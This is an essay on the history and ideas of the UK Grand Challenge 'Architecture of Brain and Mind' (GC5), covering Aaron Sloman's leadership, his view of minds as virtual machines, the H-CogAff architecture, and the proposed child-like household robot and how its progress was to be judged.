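# Aaron Sloman and the UK Grand Challenge "Architecture of Brain and Mind" (GC5)

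## The UK Grand Challenges exercise and how Sloman came to lead GC5

"The Architecture of Brain and Mind", or Grand Challenge 5 (GC5), was one of seven long-term research goals that British computer scientists adopted in the early 2000s. It aimed to explain how brains support minds, and to test the explanation by building a robot with some of the abilities of a young child. The UK Computing Research Committee (UKCRC), a panel of computing researchers from universities and industry, ran the exercise that produced the goals. Mike Denham, a professor of neural and adaptive systems at the University of Plymouth, drafted the first GC5 proposal. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, succeeded him as moderator, a role that involved leading discussion of the challenge and drafting its documents. Sloman wrote GC5's main papers and helped run its meetings until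 2010.

By 2002 Sloman had worked on the question behind GC5 for more than twenty years. Wyatt, Petters and Hogg follow his career from COGS, the cognitive science school at the University of Sussex, to Birmingham in *From Animals to Robots and Back*, a later collection in his honour. His 1978 book *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* contained the idea that people interpret what they see at several levels at once, with a guess at one level narrowing the search at the others. He returned to this idea in *Architecture of Brain and Mind* (2004), his slides for GC5. In the Cognition and Affect project at Birmingham, he studied mental architectures, which are ways of organising perception, reasoning, motives and emotions so that they work together in one system. One product was H-CogAff, a sketch of a human-like architecture. In *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* (2002), he argued that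 everyday concepts of mind rest on hidden assumptions about architecture. In July 2002, a few months before the UKCRC's first workshop, he gave a keynote talk in Cambridge, *Can we design a mind?* (2002).

### What counted as a grand challenge

The eminent British computer scientists Tony Hoare and Robin Milner began the exercise. Hoare later dated the idea to about 2000, in a talk printed in Kavanagh and Hall (2008), *Grand Challenges in Computing Research Conference 2008*. A journal of the Association for Computing Machinery had invited him to write about grand challenges for the new century. He wanted to revive an old goal of his, a tool that proves programs correct, and he listed criteria for telling a grand challenge from everyday research problems. He had also visited the Computing Research Association in the United States, which was running a similar initiative. *UK Grand Challenges*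 (2006) adds that a 2001 international review of British computer science had recommended large, thematic funding programmes.

Hoare and Milner (2004), in *Grand Challenges in Computing*, defined a grand challenge as a goal that researchers recognise one or two decades in advance and whose achievement the wider scientific community and the public would celebrate. It must have clear criteria for success or failure, and success is not guaranteed. They gave the mapping of the human genome as an example of success, and the mathematician David Hilbert's programme of about 1900 to secure the foundations of mathematics as an example of failure, though it led Church, Gödel and Turing to advances nobody had imagined.

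The British Computer Society's *Criteria of maturity for a Grand Challenge* put the scale at perhaps a thousand person-years of work, spread over many countries and ten years or more. It also required that scientists formulate the challenge themselves, as a focus for research they wanted to do in any case. A proposal did not have to meet every criterion. In his later draft, Denham treated the criteria as questions and answered them one at a time. He addressed whether the motive was curiosity about basic science, whether anyone could tell after fifteen years if the project had succeeded, whether it avoided work that companies would do anyway, why it had been so difficult so far, and why it should be feasible now.

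Two rules shaped the exercise. The committee would never reject a submission, and nobody was to ask where the money would come from. In *The UK Grand Challenges Exercise*, Hoare and Milner (2004) explained the first rule by saying that the UKCRC did not want to take over the funding agencies' job of selection. They called the second the primary principle and said it was meant to protect purely scientific judgement. They added that research towards a grand challenge deserved no higher standing than exploratory work or work with nearer goals.

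The rule against discussing funding was slightly at odds with the purpose of the exercise. The BCS explained that the UKCRC wanted a collection of challenges that funding bodies could selectively adopt as a basis for policy. When asked in 2008 why so many researchers had responded, Wendy Hall, who by then chaired the steering committee, suggested that they were curious and that some thought there might be money in it.

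### The Edinburgh workshop

In 2002 the UKCRC appointed a nine-member programme committee, chaired by Hoare, and issued an open call for ideas. The call asked for imaginative thinking free of historical legacy, commercial application and short timescales, and drew 109 submissions. The workshop took place at the National e-Science Centre in Edinburgh from 24 to 26 November 2002, by invitation only and with limited space. Milner thought that 64 people came, and told the 2008 meeting that this was the one thing the organisers could have done better.

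Before the workshop, the committee sorted the submissions into four categories based on the topics people had sent in: strong software engineering, the architecture of ubiquitous computing, "humanly-oriented computing", and the modelling or design of a brain or organism. At Edinburgh, a panel for each category had to consider every submission in it, whether or not the author was present, and propose one or two ideas that reflected the consensus of those submissions as far as possible. The four panels produced seven draft proposals. Besides GC5, these covered computer models of whole organisms, the science of ubiquitous computing, the engineering of ubiquitous computing, the management of a lifetime's digital memories, dependable software, and non-classical forms of computation. In January 2003 the UKCRC put the drafts on the web and opened an email discussion of each.

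A panel that may reject nothing and must produce one or two proposals has to merge. GC5 is a clear case of this.

### Sixteen submissions and one draft

In *The Architecture Of Brain And Mind*, Denham listed sixteen submissions whose key aspects he was trying to combine. One was Sloman's "Architecture for a mind: requirements and designs", submitted in October 2002. Denham had contributed one on the microcircuits of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer.

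Denham gave only the titles of the sixteen, but these show that their aims differed. Steve Furber, a computer engineer at Manchester, proposed "A Real-Time Computer Simulation Of The Human Brain". Mark Lee's "e-Brain" was also a large-scale brain modelling experiment, and Roman Borisyuk wanted a theory of the brain. Owen Holland proposed "Creating Machine Consciousness". Simon Colton wanted a mathematical theory of creativity, Yaw Busia a testable theory of meaning, and Dimitar Kazakov machine learning that reflects on itself. Mark Steedman's "Unifying High- and Low-Level Cognitive Systems" addressed the gap between these two kinds of proposal.

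Denham, Sloman, Colton and Steedman sat on Panel D at Edinburgh with Leslie Smith and John Sutherland. Soon afterwards, Sloman wrote up the discussion as "Architecture of brain and mind: How to make a human-like robot". Denham's draft has the same title without the subtitle. Sloman listed his notes in *Documents about Proposal GC-5 'Architecture of Brain and Mind'*, his index of GC5 papers, with a warning that he had written them in a hurry and that they did not commit the other panel members to anything.

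Denham's subtitle was "Integrating Low-Level Neuronal Brain Processes with High-Level Cognitive Behaviours", and he described the field's problem in terms close to Steedman's title. He argued that research on neurons and research on symbolic reasoning had largely gone on separately, and that each had stalled because it lacked the other. In his view, symbolic systems failed to scale up because they had no contact with the categories that arise from a creature's physical dealings with the world, while neural mechanisms and the related machine learning failed to capture the higher levels of representation that let people reason independently of their situation. He proposed a single computational architecture, which researchers would build up through a series of working models at several levels, from cortical circuits to thought and emotion.

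The more specific ambitions changed in the merger. Denham wanted to abstract the brain's principles of operation without directly copying its chemistry and physics, which is quite different from simulating the whole human brain. Consciousness remained mostly as an open question. Denham remarked that people have no clear idea what they mean when they call a human conscious, or what it would take to apply the word to a machine. His criterion for success after fifteen years was a model that could communicate, ask for and give help, and handle objects purposefully, "in either a physical or virtual environment, or both", so a robot was only one option. In the closing part of the draft, which is preserved in his text on Furber's pages at Manchester, he conceded that understanding how the brain supports the full range of mental life would take far longer than fifteen years.

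Some of his answers to the UKCRC's questions were thin. When asked whether the challenge had the enthusiastic support of the general scientific community, he wrote about dividing the work into achievable steps and offered no evidence of support. The UKCRC also asked for phases at five-year intervals, and he promised a sequence of sub-challenges but named none. Hjalmar Gislason, who reviewed the draft on his blog in Wetware's *Grand Challenge*, found the goals broad and rather vaguely defined, though he thought the proposal was among the most intriguing of the set. He guessed that its breadth and wealth of ideas came from merging several more specific proposals, and the list of sixteen suggests he was right.

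### From Denham to Sloman

The BCS's *List of Grand Challenges* describes a moderator's duties as setting up a network, running workshops and working towards a research roadmap. Denham was moderator in January 2003, but within months Sloman was doing much of the public work. On 14 May 2003 he presented GC5 at a London workshop on grand challenges run by Foresight, a British government programme that looks ahead at science and technology. The Office of Science and Technology had picked natural and artificial cognitive systems as a trial topic for a new round of Foresight, partly because it expected disciplines to gain from working together on it. Sloman noted that the brain-modelling sections of his presentation still needed more input from neuroscientists.

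In August 2003 he wrote a two-page summary for the press. UKCRC's *News Items Archive* lists the draft under 20 August. The next day's entry concerns potential competition from Japan. Holland had passed on a newspaper report that researchers there wanted their government to spend 50 billion yen a year for three decades on a humanoid robot with the capacities of a five-year-old. In September the British Computer Society hosted a press briefing on the grand challenges in London, and the trade paper *Computing* ran a report.

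The GC5 documents give neither a date nor a reason for the change of moderator. Gislason still named Denham in the autumn of 2003, but he was working from Denham's draft, so this is weak evidence that Denham still held the post. The clearest evidence is from 2004, when Sloman's manifesto, *The Architecture of Brain and Mind*, listed Sloman as moderator and called Denham "the original moderator" in a footnote. The handover therefore happened between January 2003 and the writing of the manifesto, which Sloman finished no earlier than the end of March 2004. Denham stayed involved in the exercise. He joined the enlarged programme committee for its 2004 conference, and Sloman credited him with "much help" in his slides for that conference. A quarrel therefore looks unlikely. Denham may have been short of time or preferred his own neuroscience projects, but these are guesses, and he may have had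 some other reason.

### Leicester, Newcastle and the documents of 2004

On 5 January 2004 researchers met at De Montfort University in Leicester for a workshop on GC5, which Aladdin Ayesh organised locally. It was partly meant to help people in cognitive science and cognitive systems prepare papers for a general conference on the challenges, which the UKCRC had called for the end of March. The 2,000-word papers were due on 1 February.

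That conference took place in Newcastle from 29 to 31 March 2004, alongside one on computing education. Hoare and Milner reported that more than 150 people attended the research conference and that almost all of the fifty or so submissions were linked to one of the seven existing challenges. Sloman opened his talk with two short videos. One showed Betty, a New Caledonian crow at Oxford, bending a straight piece of wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. The other showed an eighteen-month-old child growing puzzled and frustrated while trying to join two parts of a toy train by pressing two rings together, when the join needed a ring and a hook. A few weeks later the child could do it, and Sloman asked what had changed.

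Sloman also complained that most of the best-known and most experienced AI researchers in the UK had so far shown no interest in GC5. The slides were later revised, but this one probably dates from 2004, since it proposes a conference "during 2005". He suggested that the announcements might not have reached everyone, that people were busy with projects that already had funding, that many were writing bids for European money, and that GC5 could not guarantee funding. Some, he thought, were perhaps also afraid of repeating the failed predictions of earlier AI promoters. At least two of these reasons stem from the rule that kept funding out of the discussion.

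In June 2004 Hoare presented the seven challenges, including GC5, to about sixty journalists and analysts at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, where he then worked. According to The Register's *Computing needs a Grand Challenge*, he described understanding the brain and its relation to the mind as "an ultimate joint challenge" for biology and computing.

Sloman's manifesto grew out of the email discussion and the meetings in Leicester and Newcastle. Some of it is Denham's text with light changes, including a long passage on the progress of neurobiology. Sloman added four words to the end of Denham's subtitle, "in a Functioning Robot". This restored what had been in the title of his own notes from Edinburgh and ruled out a purely virtual demonstration. Sloman wrote that a model of a creature with physical sensors in a physical world should be some sort of robot. Denham's definition of the challenge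 had included helping to control or eliminate mental disorders. Sloman moved such benefits to a section on applications and insisted that the aims were primarily scientific.

He never completed this version. It ends with the words "TO BE CONTINUED" and lacks the fuller explanation promised in the H-CogAff diagram's caption.

Sloman did publish a shorter document, a summary titled *The Architecture of Brain and Mind*, which he last revised on 14 November 2004. In it he thanked Denham for his contribution and Jim Cunningham, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, for improvements to a first draft. With small changes, the summary became the four-page GC5 chapter in the booklet that Hoare and Milner edited for the British Computer Society at the end of that year. Sloman wrote there that the project might fail because the workings of the brain could prove far deeper than anyone imagines,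 or because copying its abilities could require more computing power than would be available in the next few decades. He also explained to general readers the idea on which his case for GC5 rested, that a mind is related to its brain roughly as running software is related to the machine it runs on.

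## The argument that minds are virtual machines running on brains

Computer scientists use the term "virtual machine" in two ways. It can mean a specification for a whole class of possible systems, as "the Java virtual machine" often does. In his manifesto, Sloman called this a mathematical abstraction, which can no more cause events than the number 3 can. The term can also mean a system running on a particular computer, such as an operating system that blocks access to a file or a spelling checker that finds a mistake in a document. Sloman's case for GC5 concerned only this second kind, to which he compared minds.

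Pollock (2005), in *Virtual Machines and the Mind/Body Problem*, illustrated virtual machines with everyday examples. A user who starts the same word processor twice has one program but two virtual machines. A window on the screen is distinct from the pattern of light that displays it, because the window stays open when the monitor is off and can appear on two monitors at once.

Sloman wanted the comparison because he thought earlier accounts of the mind had failed to explain how anything worked, such as how light falling on the eye lets someone see chairs around a table, or how a child learns to talk. Some people had compared the brain to a telephone exchange, but no known exchange could make plans. Control theory had shown how feedback could make a device pursue a goal, but sceptics doubted that any number of circuits with changing voltages could account for a structured thought, such as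 working out that the angles of a triangle add up to a straight line. Computer programs offered a possible mechanism because they handle symbols as well as quantities. In Hoare and Milner's booklet, Sloman credited Ada Lovelace with recognising this around 1842, when she wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine might act on things other than numbers and even compose music.

### One computer, several operating systems

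Sloman's main example was an ordinary PC whose owner replaces Windows with Linux. In his example, only one person at a time can use the computer under Windows, but under Linux several people can log in at once and run different programs, although the components are the same. Only the sequence of states in a very large number of tiny switches differs. The owner can also install both systems and choose between them at start-up, or run both together. The hardware can also change while the software stays the same. On some computers a technician can swap a memory module or hard drive for one of a different design without stopping the system.

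The parts of a virtual machine therefore need not match the parts of the hardware. A list of every component in the PC would not include the users' accounts or show how many people could log in. Sloman thought this suggested new questions for biologists. One was whether evolution produced brain areas that switch between virtual machines, so that the same tissue serves different purposes at different times. Another was whether a process can move from one part of the brain to another as a learner becomes an expert.

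Most computer systems have more than two levels. A program that controls a factory may run on an operating system, which uses the run-time system of a programming language, which uses the basic operations of a processor. Circuits, molecules and quantum physics lie below those operations. Engineers need different concepts at different levels, and a good programmer often cannot repair a faulty circuit. Sloman warned that the brain's levels need not correspond to these.

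He also argued that people understand the levels in computers because they built them. If an alien culture had supplied the machines, scientists who could only observe and experiment on them might have taken much longer to find the right concepts. Neuroscientists are in roughly that position with the brain.

### What each discipline lacked

By 2004 brain scanning had produced many findings about which areas are active during which mental activities. Sloman expected scanners to keep improving, but he did not think this would solve the main problem, because knowing where something happens does not explain how it happens. He compared such findings to a record of which parts of a computer are active when a spelling checker runs. A scanner may also miss activity elsewhere that matters just as much.

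In his example, a computer's processor may carry out the same sequence of operations on bits when adding two numbers as when relating information in two memory locations. Which task it is performing depends on what is going on in the rest of the machine, so even a perfect record of the processor alone would not reveal which computation was under way.

This is a good argument against inferring a function from local activity, but a weaker one against neuroscience as a whole, since researchers can study many parts of the brain together and see what happens when one fails. Sloman accepted that research on brain damage and on detailed mechanisms was bringing an explanation closer. He doubted it would be enough, because abilities such as perception and learning depend on vast systems of circuits interacting with their surroundings. The behaviour of the whole is not a simple mathematical combination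 of what individual neurons do.

Psychologists study the virtual machine more directly. They investigated, for example, the stages at which children acquire concepts such as belief and desire. But in Sloman's view, most measured speed, errors and the conditions under which things happen, without proposing mechanisms.

AI researchers built mechanisms and often discovered new problems by doing so, but they usually took some level of virtual machinery for granted and did not explain how a brain could provide it. Even most artificial neural networks of the time had little in common with biological neurons. A program might therefore reproduce a human ability by means that no brain could use. Sloman still saw value in such work. He argued that studying the abilities and limits of SOAR and ACT-R, two well-known computer models of human thinking, would help specify what a better theory had to explain.

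### Why the parts had to work together

Sloman's other main argument concerned how researchers had divided up the study of the mind. Over half a century, AI, psychology and neuroscience had each split into specialisms such as vision, language, planning and the control of movement. In his GC5 slides, Sloman objected that a method that works on an isolated task may fail when it has to work with many others. In people, seeing and understanding speech can help each other before either process is complete. A vision program that produces only a finished description can't interact with language processing in this way, even if it does well on vision tests.

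Sloman asked whether anyone could combine existing vision and language systems to reproduce the effect. He thought that letting components influence each other at any time would require new styles of programming. He claimed only that separate methods were not guaranteed to combine, so researchers had to build whole systems to find out. He suggested simplifying some components at first and deepening them later.

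Sloman thought a human-like system would need more than a large collection of abilities. An insect already combines many, and giving it language would not necessarily produce the kind of self-understanding that grows in a child. A human-like system would also have to notice how its own abilities work together, and learn from that. H-CogAff, the architecture from his Birmingham project, was a sketch of how this might be possible.

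H-CogAff has three main layers. The division goes back at least to Sloman's talk *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* (1996), which described three kinds of control that might have evolved at different times.

The reactive layer responds as soon as the right conditions occur, unless another reaction suppresses the response. It has dedicated circuits for different responses, so many can happen at once. Insects may have only this layer. A purely reactive system cannot represent and compare several possible actions before it acts. Sloman's slides give the example of Freddy, a robot that researchers in Edinburgh built in the early 1970s to assemble a toy car. When Freddy could not recognise the parts in a heap, it gripped something long and thin that stuck out and moved it from side to side, which usually separated the parts. A visiting researcher, Chris Brown, had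 thought of the trick, and nothing in Freddy represented why the trick worked.

The deliberative layer adds the ability to consider actions before carrying them out. An animal or robot needs this when it has no ready response and must put together a new sequence of actions. The number of possible sequences grows very quickly with the number of steps, and with ten kinds of action there are a million sequences of six steps. Trying them all would be slow and often dangerous, so the layer builds possible plans in a temporary memory and compares them there.

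Deliberation can become overloaded because the same machinery has to handle every new problem. Sloman and his colleagues proposed an attention filter to protect urgent and important thinking from interruption by new motives. Practice can also reduce the load by transferring a solution to the reactive layer, as seems to happen when people learn to drive or to sight-read music.

The meta-management layer monitors and redirects deliberation. It may detect that one goal is interfering with another, or that the system is wasting time on a problem it cannot solve. It also allows more abstract motives, such as the desire to be an honest and generous person. Sloman considered the objection that this layer would need another to monitor it, and so on without end. He replied that the layer might be able to monitor itself. He accepted that its information about the lower layers could be incomplete and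 misleading, and compared the layer to the senior management of a large organisation.

Some abilities involve more than one layer. Vision can guide a hand smoothly to a cup as part of a reactive process, but a chess player may also use the board in view as extra memory while planning a move.

Sloman did not claim to have established that human minds are organised this way. In the 1996 talk he called his account speculation and admitted that his group's programs lagged far behind it. In the GC5 slides he described H-CogAff as hypothetical, said the diagram left out many necessary parts, and asked for much more work on other architectures.

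### Working at several levels at once

Since no discipline had the whole answer, Sloman wanted researchers to work bottom-up from brain mechanisms, top-down from mental abilities, and "middle-out". He did not define "middle-out", which usually means starting at an intermediate level and working in both directions. He expected partial results at each level to narrow the search at the others. For example, a theory of planning that needs operations no brain could perform cannot be right about people, even if it works well in a robot.

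The manifesto set three tasks for different groups to pursue in parallel:

- Build a series of computer models of brain function, at several levels of abstraction, that support as many mental abilities as possible. The booklet labels this work bottom-up.
- Catalogue typical human abilities, such as those that young children share, and turn them into design goals for a robot and questions for scientists who study people and animals.
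- Develop a theory of architectures that can combine all these mechanisms, and test it with increasingly sophisticated working models. The booklet labels this work top-down.

The model-builders would take the requirements for their systems from the catalogue. When a model failed, they would analyse why and pass the results to the people working on the other tasks.

Sloman did not expect the brain models and the robot to merge during GC5. A robot with an artificial brain made from simulated low-level components was out of reach for the foreseeable future. He thought that in fifteen to twenty years researchers could build a robot that used more abstract models, and could show separately that brain-like mechanisms might plausibly do the same work.

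### Neurons first or abilities first

The participants disagreed about how much biological realism to require, and when. In his original draft, Denham wanted strong biological and psychological realism from the start, so that the work would interest neurobiologists and neuropsychologists. Sloman's chapter in the 2004 booklet kept brain simulation as one strand of the project but allowed researchers who were building mental mechanisms to ignore biological realism at first and add it gradually.

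Chris Huyck's group at Middlesex University argued most firmly for starting with neurons. In *Bottom Up Brain Architecture Development based on Biologically Plausible Neurons*, Huyck, Ramalingam and Hassan proposed an architecture using cell assemblies, groups of neurons that form by firing together. In *Collaboration and Competition*, the last part of their talk, they called the bottom-up approach "the correct way" to develop a brain architecture. They added that they did not have all the answers and invited other groups to contribute competing modules. In its notes in *Grand Challenges of Computer Science*, the group planned to start with a virtual robot and then move to a real one.

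In *Developing Artificial Intelligence by Modelling the Brain*, Huyck argued that AI researchers should use what is known about humans because they are the only truly intelligent system that anyone knows. He also expected a system built this way to overcome two problems with the AI of the time: its symbols had no connection to the things they stood for, and its programs worked only in narrow domains.

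Steve Furber's group at Manchester also started from neurons but claimed less for the method. In *High-Performance Computing for Systems of Spiking Neurons*, Furber, Temple and Brown described it as "a viable complement to top-down modelling". They proposed a computer for simulating large systems of spiking neurons, which communicate by brief electrical pulses, and this idea led to the SpiNNaker machine. According to New Electronics' *modelling the brain*, Furber realised in 2005 that nobody knew how much of a neuron's biological detail was essential for processing information and how much served other purposes, such as keeping the cell alive. He therefore wanted to represent this detail in software that researchers could change.

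Furber's group agreed with Sloman about the gap in knowledge. The UKRI description of one of the group's grants, *A scalable chip multiprocessor for large-scale neural simulation*, states that knowledge of neurons and brain scans barely begins to explain how the brain works, and that the answer probably lies at intermediate levels. The group wanted to reach those levels by working up from neurons. In his 2008 slides on GC5, Furber described the challenge as a move from neurological reality to abstract computer models.

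Sloman objected that researchers who took a purely bottom-up approach, studying only the smallest components, might never find the best concepts for describing the whole. Someone could know a great deal about transistors and still have no concept of a file. Researchers therefore needed an independent way to describe what the whole system does. He also warned those who started from abilities that the mechanisms they proposed might be impossible in a brain. He was content for both groups to continue as long as they shared long-term goals and learned from each other.

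This compromise made top-down results part of how the brain models would be judged. Sloman's slides list several tests for the bottom-up work, two of which refer directly to those results. Brain modellers were to explain how physical divisions in the brain relate, or fail to relate, to the functional divisions that top-down researchers identify. They were also to show that biological mechanisms are better ways to implement the abilities those researchers study.

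Later work gave some support to both sides. In *Questions Arising from a Proto-Neural Cognitive Architecture*, Huyck and Byrne described agents made entirely from simulated neurons that could follow commands in ordinary language, view their environment and plan, but they wrote that the development of such architectures was in its infancy. *Nengo*, a 2014 paper on software for modelling brains, reported that cognition had not emerged from large models that reproduced neural data in detail, and perhaps never would, while other researchers had solved difficult problems without respecting biological constraints. The software was meant to connect the two levels, so the paper's writers had an interest in pointing out the faults of both approaches. Even so, their diagnosis is close to the one Sloman had made ten years earlier.

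### Whether minds are virtual machines or only could be

The comparison with computers helps with an old puzzle about how thoughts can have effects. If physical events in the brain are enough to cause every movement of the body, thoughts seem to play no part in causing them. Sloman (1998), in *Supervenience and Implementation*, answered that virtual machines have causal powers even though the physical machines they run on are causally complete. Pollock also held that software can interact with the physical world without leaving a gap in the physical account. He added that the existence of virtual machines "shows something about logic, not about metaphysics".

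This makes it possible that minds are virtual machines but does not prove it. A section of Sloman's booklet chapter is headed "Minds are machines: virtual machines", but its text begins with the weaker claim that minds are in some ways like software.

In Pollock's account of how scientists justify such claims, Benjamin Franklin's kite experiment showed only that an electric discharge is present when there is lightning. To conclude that a lightning bolt is a column of electrons, scientists also had to show that this would explain its appearance and its power to set things on fire. By this standard, correlations between brain activity and mental activity are like Franklin's result. Showing that minds are virtual machines would also require a detailed explanation of perception, reasoning and emotion on that basis. Sloman did not have such an explanation in 2004, and GC5 was a proposal to look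 for one.

Pollock also discussed a difficulty that arises because the same word processor can run on different hardware. Some philosophers have made a similar point about minds and concluded that each individual mental event is a physical event, but that no type of mental event matches a type of physical event. Pollock found this view odd because it doesn't explain why some physical events are thoughts and others are not, and he could not see what would count as evidence for it.

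Because different mechanisms can produce the same abilities, a successful robot would demonstrate only one way to produce them. If researchers then showed that neurons could support the same design, they would know that brains might work that way. To find out whether brains actually do, they would need further evidence, such as whether the robot makes the same mistakes as people and develops in the same way.

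Sloman was often more cautious than the heading in the booklet. In *Virtual machines and consciousness*, he and Chrisley proposed only as a "tentative hypothesis" that the word "consciousness" refers to aspects of information processing. In the manifesto, he left open whether known kinds of computing machinery could reproduce all the main functions of brains, and hoped that research on brains would reveal kinds of virtual machine that nobody had yet invented. He also questioned whether brain-like systems would allow the clear separation between hardware and software that lets programmers ignore how a chip works. For example, a robot moving through a natural environment might have to meet timing constraints at every level.

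In *Virtual Machines*, Scheutz (2014) later developed Sloman's line of thought by treating the mind-body problem as a case of the general problem of how one machine can implement another. He proposed a formal framework to define implementation.

Sloman's caution makes his general claim easier to defend but harder to test. If a virtual machine can be of a kind nobody has yet described, it is hard to say what discovery about the brain would prove him wrong. A specific design such as H-CogAff is easier to test, because researchers can build it and see which abilities it produces.

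## The child-like robot and how progress was to be judged

Sloman wanted researchers to test such designs by building a robot for the home. In the booklet that Hoare and Milner edited, he proposed that within 15 to 20 years they should demonstrate a robot "with some of the general intelligence of a young child". It would learn its way round a typical home and do some of the housework. It would know what it was doing and why, and be able to discuss other ways of doing it. It would also understand simple stories about its world, including some that involve people's motives and feelings. One test he suggested was whether it could help a disabled or blind person cope without human help.

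Sloman's manifesto gives a more concrete list of chores. The robot might open and shut doors, move furniture, fetch cups and cutlery from drawers and cupboards, fill a kettle and boil water, fold clothes and put them away, and put a packet of biscuits on a plate. It might carry things up and down stairs, including a tray with cups of tea. It might also work out what a person or another robot can see, and use this to decide how to help.

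The planned robot was much less than a copy of a child. In his slides, Sloman wrote that a robot with all the characteristics of a typical child, including its physical skills, likes and emotional responses, was unlikely in the foreseeable future. The manifesto had said the same of a robot with a full artificial brain. The 15- to 20-year target therefore depended on choosing the right simplifications, and Sloman saw that critics might call this cheating. He argued that if blind or disabled people found the robots useful, that would be evidence against the charge.

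If the robot was useful, that could show that the chores had not become trivial, but not that the robot understood them. Sloman gave the example of chess, where engineers had built machines that played as well as the best people, but none that understood what it was doing and could explain its strategy to a weaker player.

### A newborn, a child or an adult

The people discussing GC5 disagreed about which stage of human life to model. Some wanted to build an artificial newborn with general learning abilities and then train it. DARPA, the American defence research agency, was sponsoring work on an adult-like personal assistant. Sloman preferred to model a child. He gave its age as two to five on one slide, two to four on the next and three to five in the manifesto. He called the range illustrative in *Metrics and Targets for a Grand Challenge Project*.

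He objected to building an artificial newborn mainly because it is very hard to find out what newborns can do. He also doubted that general learning mechanisms would be enough, because millions of years of evolution had probably given babies something more specific. He quoted John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who thought children were very likely born with a tendency to interpret what they sense in terms of objects that persist even when out of sight. Anyone who built an artificial newborn would have to guess at such mechanisms.

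An older child talks, asks for help and attempts complicated tasks with varying success, and developmental psychologists had already learned much about what such children can do. Sloman suggested finding out how a five-year-old's mind might be organised and then working backwards, since whatever happens in a newborn must be able to produce that organisation. Studying the older child could therefore make the newborn easier to study. He was happy for researchers to do both at once, as long as they talked to each other.

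Sloman advised against the adult assistant. An adult's expertise mixes general human abilities with knowledge of a particular culture and the history of one life, so he expected a working assistant to contain many ad hoc solutions. A child of four or five can still move to almost any culture and grow up as part of it, which he took as a sign that more of the child's mind consists of what all people share. His argument concerned what scientists would learn and did not address which machine would be easier to build.

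### Working back from a distant goal

Sloman recommended that GC5 researchers plan backwards from their long-term goals, which he called backward chaining, instead of choosing their next step by looking at what they had already achieved, as researchers usually do. They would describe the abilities they ideally wanted, even if these might take decades or centuries to achieve. They would then simplify the description to get a goal for twenty years ahead, and simplify it further for ten years, five, three and one. He warned that without such milestones, many people who claimed to be contributing to GC5 would continue what they were going to do anyway. He also expected early work to reveal that researchers had misunderstood some of the problems, and that they would then have to reorganise the plan.

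Sloman's method for describing the goals came out of discussions with DARPA, whose director, Tony Tether, asked for metrics of progress at a meeting in November 2002. Sloman drafted notes in reply the following month, according to his index of GC5 papers. He argued that a target could be precise without being a number, and proposed several hundred or even thousands of short scenarios, like scenes from a film script, in which a child or robot displays some ability.

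In his worked example, a child wants a box from a high shelf. In the easiest version a ladder is already in place, and the child climbs it and fetches the box. In harder versions the ladder is too far to one side, or lies at the other end of the room, or the child has to use a mallet to build it from rungs and rails. In one version the rungs fit loosely, and the child assembles the ladder but refuses to climb it.

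Many of the scenarios were to have a matching "meta-scenario", in which the child shows some understanding of what it did. If asked why it is climbing the ladder, it should answer that it wants the box. "To increase my height above the floor" would be accurate but inappropriate. If it refuses to climb, it should be able to explain the danger and perhaps suggest nails or glue. Sloman also wanted negative scenarios, describing what a project will not attempt, so that readers would not expect too much.

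Researchers could measure progress by arranging 200 scenarios roughly in order of difficulty and awarding points for them. Sloman's illustrative timetable went from 10 points after the first year to 200 after the tenth, though he warned that any single number would be misleading. He also accepted that scenarios describe only behaviour, which infinitely many mechanisms could produce. To narrow the possibilities, he required the robot to handle a large set of scenarios without specific programming or training for each one.

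### The crow and the toy train

Many of these scenarios require the perception of affordances, the subject of the two videos that opened Sloman's Newcastle talk. Affordances, a term from the psychologist James Gibson, are the opportunities for action, and obstacles to it, that surroundings offer. Sloman distinguished perceiving them from seeing an object's structure. The child with the toy train could grasp and move its parts, so he presumably saw their shapes and arrangement, but not that two rings cannot hold each other. Betty the crow seemed to see that a straight wire could become a hook.

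On one slide, Sloman wrote that Betty seemed to understand something about hooks that the child did not. On another, he put "maybe??" next to this claim. If so, her brain could represent an object that did not yet exist, along with the actions that would produce it. A household robot would need the same ability, and Sloman asked how a computer or a brain might provide it.

The evidence from Betty looked strong at first. Scientific American's *Crafty Crow Rivals Primates in Toolmaking* reported that after her first success she bent the wire in nine out of ten valid trials. *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) later described an experiment in which 18 wild-caught crows made 85 hooked tools from plant stems. Ten of the birds deliberately bent the shafts, and one wedged its tools into holes and pulled them sideways, as Betty had done with her wire. Betty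 was also caught in the wild when young, so she may have been following a routine her species already used.

Rutz and colleagues did not rule out that Betty understood the task. In a later study she bent straight strips of aluminium and partly straightened U-shaped ones, which suggests some flexibility. But the original experiment had no control in which a straight wire would have worked. If she had bent the wire there too, her bending would have been poor evidence that she understood hooks.

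This is awkward for Sloman's argument. He had compared Freddy, with its borrowed trick for separating parts, to newborn deer, which can run with the herd because evolution has prepared them to. Evolution may also have partly prepared Betty to make hooks. The comparison with the child is also uneven, because the tasks differed. According to *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, a later study of cockatoos, children given Betty's task failed it up to the age of five, and most succeeded only at eight. A robot with the abilities of a typical four-year-old would probably fail it too.

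The toy train is a better example because Sloman's question about what changed as the child learned does not depend on the crow.

### Whether anyone could tell if GC5 had failed

Hoare and Milner called for clear criteria of success or failure, which were difficult to set for GC5. Denham had at least proposed a target of a working model with a few practical abilities after fifteen years. But none of the likely reasons he listed for failure would show that the ideas behind GC5 were wrong: funding agencies losing patience, a shortage of researchers with broad enough knowledge, neuroscientists' reluctance to take part, and waning public interest.

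In his manifesto, Sloman denied that GC5 had a well-defined end point. He thought it was more like curing cancer than landing a person on the moon or proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Doctors can cure some cancers permanently and treat others partially, but for some they can only relieve symptoms. Each advance is valuable, although nobody can say when the whole task will be complete. He also compared GC5 to understanding the human genome, "as opposed to merely mapping" it. The mapping was Hoare and Milner's example of success, so Sloman was pointing to the part of that work that had no clear end.

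The comparison with cancer is a good reply to anyone who demands a single final test, but GC5 still needed milestones with tests as clear as checking whether a cancer treatment helps patients live longer. The manifesto described defining these milestones as a major task that still lay ahead. The ladder scenarios show what such tests might look like, but Sloman offered them only as an illustration.

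The 15- to 20-year target was the nearest thing GC5 had to a criterion, but its wording is loose. The robot needs only "some of" a child's general intelligence and the ability to perform "a subset" of domestic tasks. Read generously, this would allow a fairly limited household robot with a language system to pass, whereas a strict reading would require the robot to understand hopes and fears and look after a blind person alone.

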